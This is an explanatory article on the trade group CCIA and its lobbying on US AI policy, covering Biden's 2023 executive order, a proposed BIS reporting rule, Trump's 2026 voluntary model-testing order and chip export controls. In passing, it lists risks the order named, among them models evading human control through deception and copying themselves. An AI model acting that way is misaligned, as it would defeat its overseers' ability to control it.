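# Matt Schruers and CCIA on US federal AI policy, from Biden's 2023 order to Trump's AI Action Plan

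## Matt Schruers, CCIA and the response to Biden's 2023 AI order

Matt Schruers is a lawyer who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a Washington trade group for large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required developers of very large AI models to report to the government on how they trained, tested and protected them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and called for an AI Action Plan. CCIA lobbied both administrations, mostly through documents that its staff wrote and signed.

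Schruers joined CCIA in 2005 from the law firm Morrison & Foerster. He became its vice president for law and policy in 2010, according to CCIA's later announcement of his appointment as chief operating officer. In December 2019 the board voted to make him president, succeeding Ed Black, who had run the group since 1995. CCIA's announcement (2019) lists his specialisms in private practice as intellectual property, the liability of online intermediaries, antitrust, and regulatory and appellate litigation. His official biography, CCIA's *Matthew Schruers*, adds a law degree from the University of Virginia and more than ten years of part-time teaching at Georgetown and American University. AI is on neither list, though copyright and liability for what users do both became large parts of CCIA's case on AI.

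### Whom CCIA represents and how it lobbies

CCIA was founded in 1972, has its main office in Washington and others in Brussels and the United Kingdom, and says its members employ more than 1.6 million people. In October 2025, Schruers listed twenty members in a sworn declaration, reprinted in the *Appendix to Emergency Application for Vacatur* (2026), for a lawsuit against a Texas law on app stores. The list includes Amazon, Apple, Google, Intel and Meta, as well as smaller or less AI-centred firms such as Pinterest, Deliveroo and eBay. It does not include Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI or Anthropic. NVIDIA's *Public Policy Engagement* (2025) mentions the company's membership of the Semiconductor Industry Association and two other technology groups but not CCIA, though it does not claim to be complete.

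The members' interests depend on what they sell. Google, Meta and Amazon train large models, so a duty to test or report on such models would apply to them. Amazon and Google also rent computing power to other companies for training, so rules about data centres and foreign customers affect them too. Intel makes chips and has a stake in where it may sell them. A company like Deliveroo is more likely to buy AI than to train a huge model, and has more to fear from rules on particular uses. All these firms benefit from having few AI-specific obligations and from liability that falls on somebody else. They also benefit from public work that no single firm wants to pay for, such as developing testing methods and technical standards.

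A president can change policy without Congress by issuing an executive order, a written instruction to federal agencies. The agencies then work out the details, and this stage gives a trade group most of its chances to influence the policy. An agency can publish a request for information if it wants outside views before deciding on a policy. Once it has a draft, it normally publishes a proposed rule and takes written comments before finalizing it. An agency in a hurry can issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented.

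CCIA began responding to Biden's order within weeks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, had to write guidance on AI testing, and its request for information gave the public until 2 February 2024 to reply. CCIA submitted its own comments. It also joined eleven other groups in signing the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Coalition Multi Trade NIST Extension Request*, a letter asking for more time. Joint letters show an agency that many industries share a complaint, and they let a company object without being named. CCIA also issues press statements, publishes economic research and files lawsuits.

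Most of this work appears under the names of CCIA staff other than Schruers. Joshua Landau, senior counsel for innovation policy, signed the NIST comments and spoke for CCIA on AI regulation on the day of Biden's order. Ali Sternburg, vice president for information policy, spoke on copyright that day. Jonathan McHale, another vice president, speaks for CCIA on trade (CCIA, 2026). Matt Mandel leads the federal affairs team, and CCIA (2026) announced his appointment in July 2026.

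Schruers spoke on AI under his own name in March 2026. CCIA and three other associations had written to the White House about its dispute with the AI company Anthropic, objecting to the treatment of an American firm as a supply chain risk. In CCIA's accompanying release (2026), Schruers asked for "clear process and business certainty". Later that month, he warned that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Neither remark concerns Biden's order, though the second is close to what Landau had said in 2023.

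### What Executive Order 14110 required

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) runs to 36 pages in the Federal Register and covers civil rights, immigration, labour, privacy and the government's own use of AI. Section 4.2 imposed binding requirements on the companies that train the largest models.

It applied to dual-use foundation models, which the order defined as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), useful across many contexts, and able to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples of such tasks were making it much easier for a non-expert to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards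 to block such uses.

Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from any company that was developing such a model or had shown that it intended to. The company had to disclose its current and planned training activities and how it protected them from intruders. It also had to report who held the model's weights (the file of learned parameters, which anyone who steals it can run), how it secured them, and the results of red-teaming (structured attempts to make a system misbehave). Until NIST had written its red-teaming guidance, companies were to report whatever tests they had run on biological weapons, hacking, influencing real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

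Because no AI statute gave the Commerce Department the power to demand these reports, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. He presented the reports as a way to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". He used a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, for a related set of duties, under which American cloud companies would have to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large model on their machines. Amazon and Google could therefore expect to report on both their own models and their customers.

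Until Commerce set its own criteria, the order used computing thresholds to decide who was covered, because it is fairly easy to count the operations used to train a model but hard to measure whether the model can help build a weapon. The threshold for models was 10^26 operations, or 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. A cluster exactly at that threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would take 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to train a model to the general threshold. Real clusters run well below their maximum and would take longer.

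Section 4.2 required companies to inform the government, but it did not require a licence or give any official the power to stop a training run or hold back a release.

### The statement of 30 October 2023

CCIA responded that day in a press release announcing that it had filed comments on AI requested by the Copyright Office. In the second paragraph, CCIA (2023) mentioned that Biden had "issued an executive order today" and described only the parts on copyright and patents. The release did not mention the reporting duties, the thresholds or the Defense Production Act. Landau pointed out that CCIA's members had built leading models and supplied the cloud services on which many others were trained, and called for a "thoughtful, risk-based approach" to regulation. Sternburg argued that existing copyright law, including fair use, was enough for now.

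Other associations were blunter. In reactions collected in FedScoop's *Tech groups push back on Biden AI executive order*, Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a group that campaigns against internet regulation, called the order an "AI red tape wishlist" and said that it put any investment in AI at the mercy of "the whims of government bureaucrats". That is hard to reconcile with section 4.2, which gave officials information but no power to shut anything down. Tom Quaadman of the US Chamber of Commerce, which saw promise in the order, made a narrower and better complaint. He thought the short, overlapping deadlines would leave too little time for outside input and produce badly informed rules, and he warned agencies to stay within the limits Congress had set. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) offered "top-level support" and welcomed the focus on high-risk uses, but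 objected that the duties on companies did not match those risks well.

Membership does not explain the difference in tone. FedScoop named Google among the companies behind both NetChoice, which attacked the order, and SIIA, which partly welcomed it. Google was also a member of CCIA, which barely commented. Companies may find it useful to belong to groups that take different positions.

CCIA's mild response has several possible explanations. The phrase "risk-based" reveals little about its position, because Biden's officials could have used it to describe their own thresholds, and Lekas used the language of risk both to praise and to fault the order in the same statement. CCIA may have had no objection to reporting, may not have worked through the 111-page order in an afternoon, or may have preferred to save its arguments for the agencies. The last explanation best fits the next three months,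 when CCIA sent NIST detailed and mostly cooperative advice, though it still did not state its view of the reporting duty itself.

### Existing law first

CCIA had already published the thinking behind Landau's phrase. On 27 June 2023 it released a white paper, *Understanding AI* (CCIA, 2023), to give policymakers basic definitions and some broad recommendations. The paper describes AI as a family of technologies, used for anything from translation to spotting potholes, so a rule designed for one will not suit another. It argues that law should therefore govern outcomes, regardless of how they come about. If a bank may not discriminate in lending, it should make no difference whether a clerk or an algorithm turned the applicant down. Otherwise firms will choose between people and machines according to which the law treats more leniently. *Understanding AI* argues that discrimination law,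 intellectual property law and product liability already deal with "the vast majority of concerns", and that legislators should add new rules only where AI raises a distinct problem or existing law has failed.

CCIA opposed a new AI agency, arguing that it would duplicate regulators who already know their fields, such as the housing department on housing discrimination. It was open to NIST or a similar body coordinating those regulators. It also wanted stricter obligations for higher-stakes uses. In its view, medical diagnosis would call for human supervision and extensive disclosure, while content moderation and video games might need little or no human review. CCIA members such as Meta and Google moderate content on an enormous scale, and many people would dispute that this work is as low-stakes as video games.

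The paper is most specific on liability, where the interests of CCIA's members are also clearest. CCIA likened providers of computing power to common carriers and argued that they should generally not be responsible for what an AI system produces. It said developers may be accountable for defects inherent in a model's design, and gave the example of a developer who *intentionally* builds a model that marks down people of colour as credit risks. A business that runs the system would be responsible for its own use of it, but not for design flaws or for a user who asks it for something defamatory. CCIA defended this division as placing liability on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. The principle is sound, and it also leaves cloud companies with almost no liability.

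CCIA's approach works reasonably well for a biased loan decision, because the harm recurs, the victims can find out about it and complain, and an agency with the right powers already exists. It works much less well for the dangers that Biden's order singled out. The white paper doesn't discuss weapons, automated hacking or models that escape human control. CCIA sorted risk by use, but a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen is dangerous before anyone uses it. The novice would be committing a crime, but a claim against the developer would come after the deaths. Under CCIA's scheme, that claim would depend on whether a dangerous ability behind imperfect safeguards is a defect "inherent to the design", a question the paper leaves open.

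The paper appeared four months before the order, when few people in Washington were drafting rules for such models, and it does allow for new law where old law fails. The comments that Landau signed for CCIA (2024) in answer to NIST's request go further into the subject and are more candid than trade-group filings usually are. Landau wrote that "members lack knowledge" in some areas, such as how to evaluate whether a model will withhold knowledge of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Landau added that good benchmarks for generative AI did not yet exist, and that members would welcome government research to produce them. Landau also wrote that unclear risks under existing law had "sometimes stymied" red-teaming on weapons and on child sexual abuse material, since a tester who gets a model to produce the latter may have created illegal images. CCIA asked for guidance on how to do this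 testing legally.

Some of the advice was stricter than the white paper suggests. CCIA said red-teaming should continue before and after release, because attackers do not stop at a milestone or follow a checklist. It wanted the requirement to cover small companies as well as large ones: "an entity should never build an AI system it is incapable of red-teaming", alone or with an outside consultant. CCIA also proposed a national centre for disclosing AI vulnerabilities, modelled on the public catalogue of software flaws, so that one firm's discovery would reach the rest. The red-teaming rule is awkward for CCIA's members in light of the admission about weapons. If they cannot evaluate a model for weapons knowledge, and no consultant can either, then by CCIA's own standard they should not be building it. Landau did not draw that conclusion, and offered instead to develop best practices jointly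 with government.

Landau also used the filing to seek more familiar protections for members, including guidance that covered the businesses that deploy and use AI as well as its developers. Landau doubted that watermarks would ever reliably identify AI-generated material, and suggested that punishing people who use it to deceive might work better. The filing also urged NIST to build on international standards. Axios (2024) reported that technology companies were likewise pressing NIST for guidelines that would at least aim to work worldwide.

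CCIA still used the white paper after the NIST comments, attaching it to a September 2024 filing on Taiwan's draft AI law as its recommendations for effective governance (CCIA, 2024). That month the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, proposed a rule to make the reports under section 4.2 quarterly. CCIA's strongest argument against binding safety rules was that nobody yet knew how to test these models well. That argument is weaker against a reporting requirement, because a company can report the tests it has run, and the ones it could not run, without waiting for a good benchmark.

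## Reporting to the government on large AI models, 2024 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its proposed reporting rule on 11 September 2024 and gave the public a month to comment. CCIA replied on the last day, 11 October, in a filing signed by Gabriel Delsol, a policy manager, rather than by Schruers. In it, CCIA took a position on compulsory reporting for the first time, accepting the duty but asking BIS to make it lighter.

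BIS had already collected this information once, through a mandatory survey it sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, the models covered by Biden's order. The proposed rule would have made the survey an ongoing requirement.

### How the rule would have worked

The proposal, printed in the Federal Register (2024), covered US citizens, permanent residents, anyone located in the country, and any organisation formed under US law, including universities and foreign branches. They would have to report training runs above the order's threshold of 10^26 operations, and newly acquired or developed clusters above its threshold of 10^20 operations per second. BIS raised the networking speed that defines a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, and left models trained mainly on biological data to a separate survey. The proposal covered many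 people and organisations, but BIS estimated that only between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

A company would first email BIS a short notice, due on the 15th of January, April, July and October, listing any training of large models or acquisition of clusters, including any planned for the next six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. If BIS found a reply incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it. It would have seven days to answer any clarifying questions, though BIS could extend that deadline. A company that stopped these activities would still have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

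The questions had to cover the subjects listed in Biden's order, including training plans, the security of the model weights, red-team results and what the company had done about those results. BIS could ask other questions about safety, reliability or national security. The rule did not require a company to run any particular test or reach any score.

Because BIS was relying on the Defense Production Act, it had to justify the reporting on grounds of national defence. It argued that the armed forces and their suppliers would build these models into equipment, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and hard to hack. It also wanted to know what an enemy could do with them.

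### What CCIA asked BIS to change

In *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*, Delsol wrote that CCIA "understands and appreciates" the effort to make these models safe and reliable. Delsol did not challenge the use of the Defense Production Act or the thresholds. CCIA mainly asked for reports once or twice a year instead of four times, and for 60 days to answer questions instead of 30. It argued that quarterly reports would also burden BIS, whose staff would have to read them all.

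CCIA also wanted a company that had already reported a model or cluster, and had nothing new to add, to be able to confirm only that it was still running. BIS had already said in its introduction to the rule that companies with no changes could "make a simple notification to that effect". However, the regulatory text only let a company confirm that it had no reportable activities, and it is unclear whether continuing to run a cluster counts as a reportable activity. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) raised the same problem, which BIS could have fixed by adding a sentence.

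CCIA also asked for a list of activities that would not count as training. BIS had defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, which includes fine-tuning (further training that adjusts an existing model). CCIA's other request was for a consistent way to measure compute, citing principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Small differences in counting can affect whether a company has to report. BIS specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. A developer who counted that as one would record a run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations as 0.8 × 10^26 and conclude that the rule did not apply.

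CCIA's remaining requests were about confidentiality and predictability. BIS had promised to treat reports as confidential under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which forbids publication unless the president finds that withholding the information would harm national defence. CCIA also wanted named security protocols, a commitment to collect as little data as possible, something safer than email, and an explicit exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request federal records. It asked BIS to draw up the questionnaire through open consultation and to consult again before changing it.

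The complaint about email was hard to answer because the quarterly notices would list training runs that companies had not yet announced. The Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied for AI safety legislation, supported the rule, but its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) also recommended an encrypted platform.

### Was 5,000 hours a fair estimate?

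BIS estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents. CCIA divided this by 15 companies and got 333 hours each, or about 83 hours per quarterly report. Delsol wrote that the figure "vastly underestimates the time and resource intensity involved" but gave no alternative estimate.

The figure of 333 hours per company is what BIS expected only if it calculated its 5,000-hour total for 15 companies. BIS wrote "between zero and 15 companies". If the total was fixed regardless of the number of companies, five companies would have had 1,000 hours each. In that case, 333 hours would be the minimum per company, although the Chamber called it the *maximum* BIS expected.

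Even so, 83 hours looks low. It is about two weeks' work for one person. After surveying its members, the Chamber listed those who would have to contribute as lawyers and the teams that run the computing infrastructure, build the models, test them and forecast customers' demand for compute. Split equally among those five groups, 83 hours is about two working days each per quarter, including time to answer follow-up questions. The Chamber also gave no figure of its own. It wanted annual reports only, which went further than CCIA's position.

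The rule would not be expensive even if the estimate were far too low. If the true burden were ten times higher, each of 15 companies would spend about 3,300 hours a year, less than the work of two full-time employees. BIS described the affected companies as well resourced, and only such a company can afford a training run of this size. The Center for AI Policy was probably right to call the cost of compliance minimal compared with the cost of developing large models. Quarterly reports would still take up the time of specialists who are hard to replace, such as red-teamers, but that is a better reason to simplify the reports than to require them less often.

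### What rarer reports would cost in warning time

CCIA wanted fewer reports but did not ask BIS to lengthen the six-month look-ahead. With annual notices, a run that started in the second half of the reporting year would therefore have appeared in no advance notice. Quarterly notices would have listed every run planned at least six months in advance, and would have done so at least three months before it began.

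| Schedule | Warning of a run planned at least six months ahead | Longest wait for notice of a run decided at short notice | The same wait, plus the time allowed for detailed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, 30 days to answer (BIS) | 3 to 6 months | 3 months | about 4 months |
| Twice a year, 60 days (CCIA) | 0 to 6 months | 6 months | about 8 months |
| Once a year, 60 days (CCIA) | 0 to 6 months, or none in the second half of the year | 12 months | about 14 months |

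The last column leaves out the time BIS would need to write its questions, so the real delays would be longer.

Quarterly reports could also come too late. A cluster at the reporting threshold, running at a third of its theoretical speed, would complete a 10^26 run in about five weeks. A company could therefore plan and complete a run and find a dangerous ability before its next notice was due. Hamza Chaudhry (2024) made this case in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Chaudhry argued that a model's abilities can change in important ways within days, and asked that companies report unforeseen dangerous behaviour within a week of discovering it, in addition to filing quarterly reports.

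How much a delay matters depends on the information. The location of a data centre will still be useful a year later, but a test result showing that a model can find serious flaws in widely used software may not be. BIS could not have stopped a training run under this rule, so early notice would mainly have helped the government prepare, for instance by fixing software that a new model might be able to break into. BIS could have combined full annual reports with prompt notice of new runs and alarming test results, an option that neither CCIA nor the Chamber proposed. This would have met most of the industry's complaint about workload while giving the government faster warning.

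Chaudhry also wanted the reports to contain much more. Companies would submit raw red-teaming data, including odd results they might otherwise discard, because an average can hide a single answer that helps somebody build a weapon. They would also describe the evaluators' expertise and conflicts of interest. Outside the reports, employees would get a confidential channel to BIS, and the government would keep a registry of large collections of advanced chips. CCIA, by contrast, asked for "only essential data points". The Center for AI Policy was content with BIS's schedule but warned that reporting would not make companies behave responsibly, and it urged Congress to authorise the requirements explicitly.

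### From compulsory reports to voluntary access

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office in January 2025, as NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* recounts. The revocation removed the instruction that the BIS proposal was meant to carry out. It did not affect the Defense Production Act, so a later president could order similar surveys. In its comments, CCIA had asked BIS to amend the rule, not abandon it.

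Trump took up the question again after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had formidable hacking abilities. He cancelled a signing ceremony for his first draft order on 21 May because he disliked the text. He told reporters, "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way" of America's lead, according to PBS. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

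Trump signed the final version, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for AI developers. A developer can ask whether its model is powerful enough to be a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order states that none of this authorises a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

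Officials may learn more from testing a model themselves than from a company's account of its own tests, but they learn it much later. Under the BIS rule, the government would have learned of a training run before it began, whereas the 2026 scheme begins when there is a model to test. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials had encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible. The order's test also covers only hacking, while BIS would have asked about biological weapons and self-replication too. A company that stays out of the scheme owes the government no information under it.

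### Why CCIA welcomed the June 2026 order

In a statement not attributed to a named speaker, CCIA said it "particularly appreciates" the voluntary framework and the order's "strong" safeguards for confidentiality, intellectual property, cybersecurity and nondisclosure. It argued that these would let companies work with the government on security risks without undermining innovation. TechNet, a network of technology executives, praised the partnership between government and industry just as warmly but did not single out the confidentiality terms.

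Those terms only partly match CCIA's 2024 requests. The order calls for "appropriate" protections in each area that CCIA praised, and adds limits on how the government may use a model and on the risk from insiders. CCIA had not asked for those limits in 2024, when companies were to submit reports rather than models. But the order names no security protocols, does not commit the government to collecting as little data as possible, and does not mention the Freedom of Information Act. It also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. The BIS proposal at least rested on a statute that forbade disclosure, though CCIA had considered that insufficient.

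The scheme's voluntary nature explains CCIA's change in tone better than its security measures do. A company that distrusts the government's security can decline to take part, which the BIS rule would not have allowed. CCIA might reasonably reply that the security details belonged in the framework, and the reported measures are reassuring. According to Axios, the framework restricts which employees can use a model during the review, keeps the model in a high-security environment and requires detailed logs of access.

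### The scheme since August 2026

Officials finished the framework by the order's deadline and reviewed it with companies at the White House on 4 August. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. The administration decided not to publish it. Axios reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term, and excludes open models. Many companies with less advanced systems seem likely to be left out, and those not invited to the meeting do not know what the framework contains. CCIA had asked BIS for an open consultation in 2024. Its smaller members now have less information than they did then, when anyone could read the proposed rule and object to it.

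Critics also doubt that the scheme is voluntary. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, cites two events in the weeks after the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval of a broad release. These events make it harder for a company to refuse, but they do not show that the framework itself is compulsory, because both came before officials had finished it and export controls are a separate power. The think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to set clear procedures and give companies access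 to the courts.

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) included among the unanswered questions which models it covers and who may see it. Two weeks earlier, Trump and the heads of six AI companies, including CCIA members Google and Meta, had signed a separate voluntary accord on safety controls. Under the accord, internal teams and outside auditors check a company's safeguards and report to a committee of its own board, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Under the BIS proposal, a company's red-team results would have gone to the Commerce Department.

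## The AI diffusion rule and export controls on chips

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI diffusion rule. It required a licence, with exceptions, to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, and capped the computing power that most countries could buy. CCIA had accepted compulsory reporting on large models three months earlier, but it opposed this rule before BIS published it.

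### How the rule worked

Since October 2022, BIS's restrictions on sales of these chips had applied mainly to China, Hong Kong and Macau, so Chinese companies could still obtain them through other countries. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed the new rule's aims as stopping smuggling, raising security standards and keeping the training of the most advanced models in the United States. Harithas (2025), writing for the think tank CSIS, thought the rule might be the most ambitious attempt in modern history to use technology as a tool of statecraft.

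The rule divided countries into three groups, which the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) lists in full. Companies based in the United States or 18 close allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could import chips into any of those countries without a licence after certifying how they would use them. BIS would normally refuse sales to Macau and 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule capped chip sales to every other country, including India, Brazil, Singapore and Poland.

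BIS set the caps in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip at the time, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. A capped country could import 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. BIS would normally approve sales below the cap and refuse any above it. The other limits in the regulatory text, reprinted in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), convert the same way.

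| Limit | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer's purchases in a year without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country cap after an agreement with the US government | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One approved "national" operator in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same operator in 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

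Purchases under the small-buyer exception and chips only passing through a country for manufacture, testing or storage did not count towards that country's cap. The largest exemption was for data-centre operators that BIS had approved in advance. Their chips did not count either, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

Approval came in two forms. Companies from the United States and its close allies could apply for "universal" status, which let them build in any country not under embargo. They could keep up to 25% of their computing power outside the allied group, with no more than 7% in any one country there, and American companies had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have put 70,000 of them in Malaysia, more than Malaysia's cap. Companies from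 any country not under embargo could apply for "national" status, which covered one country at a time and came with the limits in the table. Operators had to meet demanding security standards, with rules on guards, tampering, Chinese equipment and windows in server rooms.

BIS also controlled the private weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would normally refuse licences to send these weights to companies based outside the United States and its close allies. Companies based in those allied countries could receive them without a licence if they stored them securely. Open models were exempt, as was any closed model trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best open one. Perkins Coie estimated that 10^26 operations was about double what the most advanced models had used, so this part of the rule affected no existing model.

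### The joint letter of December 2024

CCIA and four other associations, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, wrote to Biden's chief of staff and national security adviser on 20 December 2024. They were responding to reports of the rule, because BIS had not published a draft. In their letter, SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024), they accepted that export controls had a role in national security but argued that caps would "cede the market" for digital infrastructure to America's adversaries. They said countries in Asia, Latin America and the Middle East might conclude that Washington wanted to hold them back, and turn to Chinese suppliers.

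The associations also doubted that anyone could enforce the caps. As they understood the plan, exporters would have to add up chip sales around the world, including foreign competitors' sales, which no company can see. The published rule largely avoided this problem because exporters didn't need their competitors' sales figures. BIS would count the TPP it had licensed for each country and post the running total online. For the small-buyer exception, the buyer had to certify that its purchases from all sellers were within the limit, though it could lie.

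The associations' doubts about BIS itself were better founded. They wrote that it could not run a worldwide licensing system with its existing resources. The rule gave BIS far more applications to judge, data centres to inspect and half-yearly reports to read. Even the rule's supporters wanted Congress to give BIS more money.

Finally, the associations complained in the letter that officials had not consulted industry properly. They had heard that BIS would class the rule as "not economically significant", although the threshold was $200 million and the AI industry was worth many times that. They were right that the label was implausible, but they overstated the law when they claimed that the correct label would have made public participation compulsory. Congress has exempted most export-control rules from the usual notice-and-comment procedure.

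### McHale's statement and the two objections

CCIA repeated the main arguments on the day BIS issued the rule. In CCIA (2025), Jonathan McHale accepted that exports of advanced technology to adversaries "raise legitimate national security issues", but objected to limits on friendly countries, arguing that such limits would make American products harder to deploy and "may incentivize adversaries and other competitors to fill the gap". McHale also criticised BIS for rushing out a complex rule in an administration's final week without a formal comment period, and asked the incoming administration to review "both the substance and process".

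BIS could have answered the objection to process without changing any cap, by publishing the rule as a proposal and considering comments before finalizing it. A company that wanted to sell 60,000 H100s to buyers in a country with room for 50,000 under its cap would still have needed a higher cap, and raising it would not have fixed the poor consultation.

The White House defended its process by citing ten months of engagement with industry, Congress and allies. Such private meetings favour the companies officials invite, and do not let outsiders check a draft for mistakes. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS said it had delayed compliance until 15 May so that companies could study the rule and comment on it first. But comments were also due on 15 May, so anybody who used all the available time would have been commenting on a rule that had just become binding.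 CCIA's complaint was therefore fair, even if BIS had broken no law.

CCIA's case against the caps was weaker for its own largest members. Amazon, Google and Meta could all have applied for universal status and built abroad without using any country's allocation, though they would still have faced the 7% and 25% limits and heavy security costs. The caps would mainly have affected operators without approval and the companies that sell chips to them. CCIA did not mention the approval route in its statement, except to object to "stringent requirements" on cloud providers and data centres.

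### Anthropic's case for the caps

Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), filed on 29 April, urged the Trump administration to keep and strengthen the rule. Anthropic argued that computing power was the main constraint on Chinese AI companies, and cited the founder of DeepSeek, one of the best of them, as saying that its chief problem was the embargo on high-end chips. It said smugglers were weakening that constraint by setting up shell companies in third countries, and that a licence requirement that applied everywhere would make it harder for these shell companies to buy chips unnoticed.

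One of Anthropic's main smuggling cases was less relevant than it looked. It involved 53,000 banned chips that went to China through a South Korean company for $12 million, or about $226 each. Anthropic priced an order of 1,700 H100s at $40 million, or about $23,500 each, so the smuggled chips were very unlikely to be the kind used to train large models. The other main case was more relevant, because prosecutors in Singapore, whose chip imports the rule capped, alleged a $390 million scheme to supply DeepSeek with servers containing Nvidia chips.

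The Singapore case supports licensing and checks on buyers more than it supports a cap, since a licensed buyer can divert chips whether or not its country has reached the 50,000-chip cap. The rule would also have let each company buy up to 1,700 H100s without a licence, and these would not have counted towards a cap. Ten shell companies with different owners could therefore have bought 17,000 H100s for about $400 million. Anthropic recognised this problem and recommended lowering the 1,700-chip limit.

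Anthropic supported the caps themselves mostly because of their effect on where companies would build data centres. Chips and electrical equipment were scarce, and some foreign governments were offering large subsidies. Without limits, Anthropic warned, the United States could come to depend on computing power abroad within three to five years. Anthropic also had an interest in the caps, because chips that stay in America are easier for American AI developers to rent or buy. But the scarcity was real, and it created a conflict between chipmakers, which benefit from more foreign customers, and developers short of chips, which may benefit if there are fewer. CCIA's statement did not mention this conflict.

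Anthropic also gave reasons to doubt that capped countries could turn to China. Huawei's newest chip delivered half the computing power per watt of Nvidia's best, and only about a fifth of the chips in its leading earlier line were free of defects. Chinese companies had ordered 1.3 million of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for their market, so China had few chips to spare for countries like Brazil or Indonesia. The associations' warning was therefore weak for 2025 but could have become stronger as Chinese production improved, particularly in countries that resented the caps. Anthropic partly allowed for this by proposing that countries with good security be allowed to move into a less restricted group.

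### How BIS dropped the rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Cooper's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler replacement. BIS also issued new guidance on AI chips overseas and, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule.

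McHale had asked for a review of the rule's substance, and the result went further than that. However, BIS did not formally remove the rule for another eighteen months. In the meantime, companies could not be sure which provisions still applied, because some provisions codified older BIS guidance.

### Three bills in Congress

CCIA turned its attention to Congress. In October 2025, Landau answered a White House request for examples of rules that held back AI. Landau wrote in *Comments of Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2025) that CCIA had found no regulation then in effect that harmed AI development. That statement covered the existing chip controls on China, so it was consistent with McHale's concession about adversaries. Landau warned instead about three bills and a planned BIS control on imported parts for data centres.

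The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control the rental of advanced chips over the internet, as it already controls their shipment. The House passed it in January 2026. Landau objected that the bill would reduce the ability of companies such as Amazon and Google to lease out computing power. The bill's supporters have a good answer, since a Chinese developer can train the same model on a thousand chips rented in Malaysia as on a thousand smuggled into China.

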